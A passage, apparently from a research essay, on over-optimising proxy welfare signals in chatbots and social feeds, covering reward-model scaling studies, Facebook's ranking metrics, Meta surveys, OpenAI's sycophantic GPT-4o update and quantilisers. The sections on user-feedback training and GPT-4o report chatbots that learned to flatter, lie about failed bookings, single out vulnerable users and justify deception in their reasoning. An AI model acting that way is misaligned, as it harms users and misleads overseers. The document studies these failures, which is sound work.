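Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it on newer models. Their gold scorer has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched up to 8,192 replies per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score at any search size. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is extremely slow. If the formula continues to hold, matching the improvement between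 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. (A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy's results almost as well, and would put the figure at 150 million.)

Aouad and colleagues prove a matching limit in a simple model where the true values of replies are independent and normally distributed. The data then contain no information about a reply that nobody compared, so an optimiser can do no better than pick the best reply that appears in the data. The best of m normally distributed values rises only as the square root of 2 ln m. In this model, ten times as many comparisons justify searching at most about ten times as many replies. A computer produced the labels in these experiments, so 300,000 of them were easy to collect. A company that relies on monthly surveys or follow-up interviews would run out of respondents much sooner.

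In Gao and colleagues' experiments, using a larger chatbot did not make the problem worse, though they tested only two sizes. The chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining might achieve. If developers collect fresh labels and refit the proxy at k evenly spaced points during optimisation, the reinforcement learning formula becomes d(α − β ln(d/k)). The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. This would help a company that keeps surveying its users, but only if α and β stay the same after every refit, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when k is large. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which retraining did slow over-optimisation, but by less with each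 round.

### The same pattern in 2026

Developers now often replace the reward model with a language model that grades each reply against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 chatbots with up to 8 billion parameters this way, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the chatbot's answers to a separate set of questions to give the gold score. On medical questions, the largest chatbot's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

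Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a chatbot can satisfy by opening every answer with a summary, whatever the content. When they randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, scores on science questions fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5, though the peak score was only about two points higher. A welfare model built from many survey questions might likewise remain useful for longer if the feed were scored on a different selection of questions each time.

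The pattern also appears without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. But not every imperfect scorer produces a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

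A gold scorer is also a model and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in Claude's grading could not make Claude's scores fall while the other judge's scores rose, but they concede that errors that change along with the chatbot could. A single gold score can also hide a problem. In the simulated robot tasks of *CriticHack* (2026), the success rate rose during training while one type of failure became more common.

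For welfare, the labels are a bigger concern. In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad, the scorer that defines true utility also labels the proxy's training data, so the labels are not systematically wrong. A real welfare model learns from ratings and surveys that omit some effects on welfare. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture this source of error, so their curves probably understate the problem.

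### Exploiting the people who give the ratings

The gold scorer in these experiments cannot be fooled, because whatever it prefers counts as better, but a chatbot that depends on people's ratings may learn to fool the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models supplied the users' messages and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations that users liked and away from those they disliked, without fitting a reward model. The experiment therefore tests what happens when the chatbot can manipulate the ratings themselves, rather than what happens when a model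 predicts them badly.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
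| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original chatbot did almost none of this except in the advice and political settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-style setting, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would do so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, and it gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. A monitor that reports only averages could miss this harm. If 2% of users each lose 5 points of well-being and the other 98% each gain 0.2, the average still rises by about 0.1.

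Two safeguards did not fully prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing in standard safety-training data reduced it only a little, even when that data made up 75% of the training data, but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests and so made it look safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

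The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, even when it included a plan to deceive the user. Williams and colleagues note that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The finding is still a reason not to treat a chatbot's stated concern for users as evidence that they are faring well.

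The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of real users plausibly do give similar ratings, and that this is enough for the chatbot to learn the behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies if users reward them, but it cannot show how often real users would.

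### Training for empathy, satisfaction and later outcomes

Few experiments have optimised anything close to welfare, and fewer have checked the result with an independent measure. One reason is that, as Anderson and colleagues observe, platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later changed what somebody did.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to raise the mood of a simulated user. A language model playing the user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score was the reward. The chatbot's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. But the same kind of simulated user supplied both the reward and the test, so the result shows that the chatbot learned to raise the simulated user's scores and provides little evidence about its effect on real people.

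*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) trained a chatbot of the same type on 4,981 short messages, using an empathy score from another language model as the reward, and evaluated it on separate tests. Empathy improved on those tests, but the chatbot still tended to flatter and agree. Flattery here is a neglected welfare variable in the strict sense, because the reward covered how well a reply addressed the user's feelings and needs but not whether its agreement was justified.

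Meta ran a larger test with real users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight placed on predicted hearts during training, and randomly assigned users to them.

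| | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" (0.72% at zero weight) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

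The main fault was treating hearts as a measure of how well the chatbot served people. The model predicted more hearts, and real users gave more, so even perfect knowledge of who would give a heart would probably have left much of the problem in place. However, the helpfulness figure also comes from a reward model, and Han and colleagues did not measure how users were doing afterwards.

The best evidence that a better label can help comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features, while shoppers had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought lacked a feature they required, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

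A language model acted as the shopper and judged the conversations. When it judged each conversation immediately afterwards, training raised satisfaction but lowered true utility until it was negative. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, though neither did. When the model instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

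Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in each way:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The simulated outcomes used in training did not have to be perfect. Their errors did not depend on what the assistant had told the shopper, so the assistant could not gain by raising false hopes. This supports the case for welfare models, because changing the label reversed the decline without any limit on optimisation. But it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, and the purchases were hypothetical. Simulating how a conversation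 will affect somebody's friendships in six months is much harder, and so, for now, is checking the simulation.

### Whether early gains are enough

Defenders of welfare models can accept these results and reply that outcomes improve before they peak, so a company could keep the gain by stopping in time. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the same order in ordinary chatbot training, where early improvements match people's preferences and exploitation comes later. They also propose a statistical warning sign that developers could use to decide when to stop. Meta's moderate version supports the reply too. It got about a third of the high-weight version's extra hearts with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the researchers did not see it repeat its goodbyes.

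Someone still has to locate the peak. Yang and colleagues could locate it because they had a gold judge, which cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they used it to grade only occasional checkpoints. For a welfare model, the equivalent is a separate study of how people are doing, which may take months to produce results.

The reply also assumes that optimisation helps at first, which is fair when the labels are sound but the model has learned them imperfectly, as in the gold-scorer experiments. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, however, the immediate judgements were themselves misleading, and true utility declined steadily during training. Stopping early would have limited the loss but not produced a gain. Satisfaction still rose, as it would have in a successful experiment, so a company tracking only satisfaction could not have detected the decline in utility.

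## What happened when platforms and chatbots optimised for satisfaction or well-being

Companies have used models trained on users' survey answers in live products since about 2015. Once a model is in a live product, publishers can adapt to it, and managers can decide that it costs too much.

These efforts have gone wrong in four ways. Sometimes publishers, or the optimiser itself, found a way to raise the welfare signal without making anyone better off. Sometimes the signal worked, but managers weakened it because people used the product less. Some companies judged their survey questions by return visits, so the new target still depended on the old one. In one case, the rest of the system adapted to a well-meant change and reversed its effect. Only the first is clearly a Goodhart failure, and a more accurate welfare model would not by itself have prevented the others.

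Most of these cases are known to outsiders only through leaked documents or what the companies chose to publish. The leaks are incomplete. For example, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, released 37 internal files in one batch but withheld two parts of a series on Facebook's main ranking metric. Companies' own papers mostly describe changes they kept. Hardly any of these accounts include both a control group and a measure of well-being that the company wasn't already optimising.

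### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for well-being. He cited research suggesting that people benefit from using social media to keep up with those they care about, and that passive scrolling may make them feel worse.

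Partnership on AI has reconstructed how this idea reached the algorithm. For years, Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of users which content they found most meaningful, on or off the platform. It built a model to predict meaningful interactions, using the panel's answers as the standard, and added the predictions to the ranking. The feed therefore maximised predicted interactions as a proxy for what the panel called meaningful, which was itself a proxy for well-being. The link to well-being rested on earlier studies of active and passive use, so causal Goodhart was a risk from the start, because happier people may simply talk to their friends more.

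Facebook did accept a drop in use. Zuckerberg told investors that a related change to its video product had cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the results in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, using leaked documents. Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face, and thirty for a substantial comment. Before adjustments for who was talking to whom, a post with ten such comments earned as much as one with 300 likes, even if the comments were insults. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new ranking.

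This is the closest case in the public record to a welfare signal failing because people gamed it. The evidence is limited because the parties were describing their own behaviour and no country kept the old ranking for comparison. Facebook told the newspaper that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true but does not address the narrower claim about what publishers did.

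Facebook then spent years patching the metric. Internal notes listed by Cameron and colleagues include plans to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments, a test of giving angry reactions less weight, and a debate over whether a sticker posted as a comment should count for less. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook reduced the problem for political and health posts in 2020, but Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix to other subjects if it meant a material loss of MSI. By then, managers were resisting changes meant to improve well-being in order to protect a metric that had been introduced for the same purpose.

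Facebook did not publish findings on whether the 2018 change made users better off, but a leaked document contains some. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 100,000 people that compared users who received the new ranking with a group that had not received it for six months. General well-being did not differ between the two groups. In a test the same year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%.

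If half of the 100,000 had been in each group, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. That is a third of the improvement that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook for six weeks, so the new ranking probably did little for the average viewer. But the comparison could not reveal harm done through publishers. If a newspaper posted angrier stories to get a higher place in the new ranking, its followers on the old ranking saw them too.

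### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook later asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

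In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often, a measure called sessions that executives watch closely. The team summarised the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but each less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

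In this case Facebook let a commercial metric override the welfare signal. Roose and colleagues give no sign that the model was wrong or that publishers had learned to fool it. In terms of M + λŴ, Facebook kept Ŵ and reduced λ. Better predictions might have helped a little, because a model that demotes fewer harmless posts may reduce visits by less, but the commercial metric would still have taken precedence. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the reporters that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

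The fall in sessions is hard to interpret. Users had judged what was bad for the world, not what was bad for them, so the stronger version may have protected other people while making the feed less enjoyable for the reader. Or it may have removed posts that people checked out of habit and did not miss. Facebook would have had to ask people how they were doing to find out which, and nothing in the published account suggests that it did.

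The tests may also have been too short even for the company's own purposes. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. They report two cases in which the effect of quality ranking on use reversed later:

| Change | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
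| Facebook removed many quality measures from the ranking for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

If the bad-for-the-world model would have followed the same course, Facebook weakened it to avoid a temporary loss. Two cases are too few to say so with any confidence, and a recovery in watch time does not prove that viewers were better off. But the two cases do show that a temporary loss can look permanent in a two-week test.

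### Where survey-based ranking has worked

Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about surveys than these two stories would suggest. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used models that predict answers to questions about single posts, such as whether a post was worth the user's time.

The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Even so, if the errors are normally distributed, using such a model to pick the top-scoring post out of 100 raises the average answer by half a standard deviation.

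In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it tried a model that predicted dislikes from small gestures such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. The share of survey answers calling posts worth users' time, or a similar score, rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common. These results are more convincing than a rise in the predicted quantity would be, because Facebook trained each model on one thing and saw another improve. But the check is not fully independent. Workshop participants said platforms test different wordings to find questions whose answers already correlate with their measures of quality.

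Surveys are also harder to manipulate than MSI, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, while anyone can comment and publishers can provoke comments deliberately. Negative signals that users volunteer can be manipulated too. Cunningham and colleagues report that some users block or report posts strategically to suppress them. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, told Roose and colleagues that a reason for limiting a model that demoted posts attracting hateful comments was that opponents could have buried a page by flooding it with abuse. A publisher can still learn which features a survey model rewards, but it cannot easily make a random sample of readers say that a post was worth their time.

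Most of the successes were on narrow outcomes that a platform can check afterwards. One participant summarised this as "a narrow scope works", and gave the example that a platform can protect teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers but will struggle to raise their general well-being. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general measures of well-being. Even large ranking changes typically shift well-being, political polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

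A small average effect can hide larger effects on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder. They describe a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users. That seems a better use of a welfare model than trying to raise everyone's life satisfaction slightly, because the company knows what it is trying to prevent and whom to study afterwards.

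Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though the workshop found no clear public evidence of this. If the correlation is real, managers would have less reason to overrule the surveys, but platforms would also be tempted to keep only the surveys that correlate with retention.

### Surveys judged by whether people come back

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since built a survey measure around return visits. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, showed users a video and asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They compared this question with two older ones, using answers from 18 countries. For each question, they tested whether adding the answer to a model of the user's behaviour and background improved its prediction of who would return the next day.

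| What the model received besides behaviour and background | Number of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 78.0% |
| How likely the user was to return for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the user's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the first question helped significantly, and the researchers treat this as evidence of its validity. The result is evidence that the question predicts return visits, but the test is a biased way to choose a measure of welfare. Someone might say that a video was a waste of time and still open the app again the next morning. A welfare model is largely meant to identify such people, but the more accurately a question identifies them, the worse it predicts who returns. A company that keeps whichever question best predicts return visits will therefore tend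 to discard the answers that distinguish visiting from benefiting.

Return visits are some evidence of value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective part of a person decides whether to open the app, so visits are a better sign of value than minutes watched. The argument is weaker for people who open an app forty times a day without deciding to.

Meta put the measure into a live ranking system through a second model, which predicted each user's answer for each video. Videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 received a fixed boost, those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to the shortfall, and those in between kept their old score. In the 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and likes rose by 0.17%. Reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. (The researchers label the figures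 both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages make more sense for sessions.)

The gain in sessions is tiny and barely distinguishable from zero, while the fall in complaints is larger and probably good for users. Nobody measured well-being, but the first version of the paper described the method as integrating "long-term user intent" into ranking. In the version published at a 2026 conference on social media, Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a next-day prediction and a two-week test do not establish effects on users' longer-run value, although they still promise in the subtitle to capture it.

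In January 2026 Meta described a related system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, called the User True Interest Survey model. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings from the main ranking system's existing predictions and some added features. The final ranking formula uses the model's score to give a modest boost to videos that probably match a viewer's interests and to demote those that probably do not. Meta also uses the model earlier, to choose which videos the ranking system considers.

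Of the videos that the old rules identified as a person's true interest, 48.3% were correct. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identifies are still mistakes. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

These results are a success for the prediction model. Meta optimised predicted answers and the actual answers improved, as they should when the model's errors don't dominate. Gao and colleagues' chatbots also improved at first, so Meta's result covers only the modest boost that the company tested. A video can also match somebody's interests perfectly and still make them lose an hour of sleep.

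The Reels question has almost the same wording as the interest question that failed to predict next-day visits in Bakhshi and colleagues' comparison. Yet Meta reports that every use of the Reels model it deployed improved its most important retention metrics. Both findings can be true because an answer about one video can be a weak predictor of a visit the next day, while a feed full of better-matched videos still brings people back. How well a survey question predicts return visits is therefore a poor test of its usefulness, even for a company that cares only about return visits.

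In both systems, Meta presents higher retention as a sign that the survey captures what people value. This ties the welfare signal back to engagement, so optimising for the survey would look like a failure if it made people happier but they visited less. Neither model shows signs of a Goodhart failure so far, but the companies' reports would be unlikely to reveal one, because they afterwards measured engagement, complaints, rule violations and the surveys themselves.

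### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

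OpenAI trains ChatGPT with a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

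A made-up example shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training then pushes the chatbot towards flattery wherever the same trade-off occurs.

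OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before launch. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, to those of the other candidates, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily.

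Two of the four failures occurred here. The optimiser gamed the approval signal, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did with simulated users. OpenAI then trusted the results of the user trial over its testers, who were the only independent check. But thumbs-up ratings measure whether people liked a reply, and OpenAI was not trying to predict how a conversation would affect anyone's life. The episode is strong evidence against treating approval as welfare, but weaker evidence about a model trained on later outcomes.

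A small trial would also have missed harm concentrated in a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to affect an average rating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of those crises the chatbot caused, or how many came from this update, which was live for only a few days. OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also called too sycophantic.

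In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and committed to blocking a release on testers' judgement even when user trials look good. That last change directly addresses what went wrong in April.

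OpenAI is less clear about what it means by long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but says that OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Meta makes the same link between value and retention. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology casts doubt on that link, because it found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. The correlation does not prove that heavy use harms people, since lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more, but it does mean that OpenAI needs further evidence before it can treat frequent use as a sign of benefit.

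Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less flattering and better at recognising distress, but some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, excerpts a December Wall Street Journal article that traces GPT-4o's popularity to training on millions of daily comparisons in which users picked the reply they preferred. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

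When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them protested (Fortune, 2026). Their attachment does not show that the model was good for them, since Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred the chatbots that left them less willing to apologise. Still, a company that removes something people say they value needs better grounds than a general suspicion of flattery. It could get them by measuring how users fare before and after such a change.

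### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which a Chinese video app promoted clips of celebrities reminding viewers to go to bed. The campaign backfired and led people to watch more at night, although nobody gamed or overruled anything. In the spring of 2022, the app promoted the clips to a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

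The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day. Yet eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues think that the reminders revealed a taste for celebrities that the recommender had missed because it rarely showed those users celebrity clips. After the campaign, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, and a smaller share of books and news. The shift was greatest in categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch. Live broadcasts, which are not part of the short-video ranking, showed no change.

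The increase in late-night use is well established, because the platform assigned users at random and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect. The explanation is less certain. The recommended share of games grew by 3.9% and that of celebrity videos by only 1.5%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users like celebrities. People who are awake at three in the morning may watch more gaming videos, so the extra viewing may have caused part of the change in the feed. Luo and colleagues expected the strongest effect on celebrity recommendations among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The researchers also cannot fully rule out that the clips worked as advertisements and made people like the app more.

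Under any of these explanations, the surrounding system adapted to a change meant to help users in a way that increased viewing. The platform had no welfare model, so this was not a Goodhart failure of one. It showed people a message about sleep but did not change the recommender's objective, which still counted every extra minute at 3 a.m. as a success. The researchers point out that other platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to learn what holds people's attention.

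The experiment also shows why adding welfare content to a feed differs from adding welfare to the feed's objective. If the objective had included even a crude penalty on minutes watched between 1 and 5 a.m., the result would have scored as a loss, and the recommender could then have learned from the same data which videos were keeping people awake.

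## Limiting how hard the welfare model is optimised

Gao and colleagues' chatbots improved before they got worse, so a company might accept that its welfare model is flawed and limit how hard the feed optimises it. Most versions of this approach, called conservative optimisation, measure caution by closeness to a baseline, such as the feed the company already runs or the chatbot it starts from.

The effect on welfare depends largely on what that baseline does to people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that ranking by engagement already contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. A feed that stays close to such a ranking will keep many of these harms.

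### Picking at random from the best options

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule called a quantiliser. It needs a trusted base distribution, which gives how often each option occurs in ordinary use. The quantiliser ranks the options by predicted value and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, a feed would rank ordinary clips by predicted welfare and show a random one from the top tenth.

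MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm of sampling from the base. The limit is tenfold at q = 0.1 and a hundredfold at q = 0.01. It holds because, at q = 0.1 for example, the rule discards nine-tenths of the base and keeps the rest in proportion, so a clip that makes up 0.1% of the base can make up at most 1% of the quantiliser's choices. The limit applies even if the company does not know which clips the model overrates.

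The earlier example of a model that greatly overrates one clip in a thousand illustrates the trade-off. The average clip is worth zero. In the third column below, the overrated clips are also worth zero, and in the fourth, each does 50 points of harm that the model misses.

| Fraction q | Share of choices that are wildly overrated | Average welfare if those clips are worthless | Average welfare if each does 50 points of harm |
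|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 0.1% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.7 | −3.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | −50 |

The best q depends on how harmful the model's worst mistakes are, which the company usually doesn't know. If those mistakes turn out to be harmless, choosing q cautiously gives up about a third of the possible gain.

Showing the highest-scoring of ten random clips stays within the same tenfold limit, since ten draws cannot make any clip more than ten times as likely to appear. It does slightly worse, averaging 1.1 instead of 1.2 when the overrated clips are worthless. According to MIRI, quantilising is the best strategy with that limit on harm.

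The guarantee is weaker over a series of choices. If harm adds up clip by clip, the tenfold limit still applies to the total harm over an evening. But if a particular run of three clips upsets someone, choosing each clip from its own top tenth can make that run up to 1,000 times as likely.

Quantilisers also do badly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose the model misses 5 points of good in a tenth of ordinary clips and 5 points of harm in another tenth, so that the missed effects cancel out on average. If the model happens to rate the harmful tenth highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 shows only those clips, and viewers lose 5 points per clip.

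*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee applies. It divides true value into the explicit score and everything the score omits, and assumes that the omitted part is not too bad on average across human demonstrations, which serve as the base. *When to use quantilization* explains the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some mistakes, but should not forget the ones they often make themselves.

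Quantilising gives the best worst-case result if there is a limit to how good the omitted welfare effects can be. If there is a limit only to how bad they can be, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the score outright gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee. A feed's unmeasured effects include friendships as well as lost sleep, so to justify quantilising, a company would have to argue that the unmeasured good is limited.

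Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, though its designer wanted it to travel. Systems that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. A company that already has a good baseline may therefore gain little from ranking its options by a poor score.

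A quantiliser can remove harms that the model detects, because it filters out clips with low predicted welfare. Harms that the model doesn't detect stay in the feed and can become up to 1/q times as common.

### Penalising distance from the baseline

Chatbot developers usually train on the reward minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting chatbot. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility rises without limit as developers loosen the penalty.

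A tight penalty also restricts real improvement. If a score is normally distributed, a KL divergence of d allows its average to rise by at most √(2d) standard deviations. A budget of 0.5 allows a rise of at most one standard deviation, whether the rise comes from better replies or from errors.

With heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can get a much higher average reward while hardly moving by this measure. Suppose the chance that a reply scores above x is 1/x³. The chatbot can then make a tiny group of extreme replies more common and leave the rest as they were:

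| Replies made more common | Normal frequency | New frequency | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
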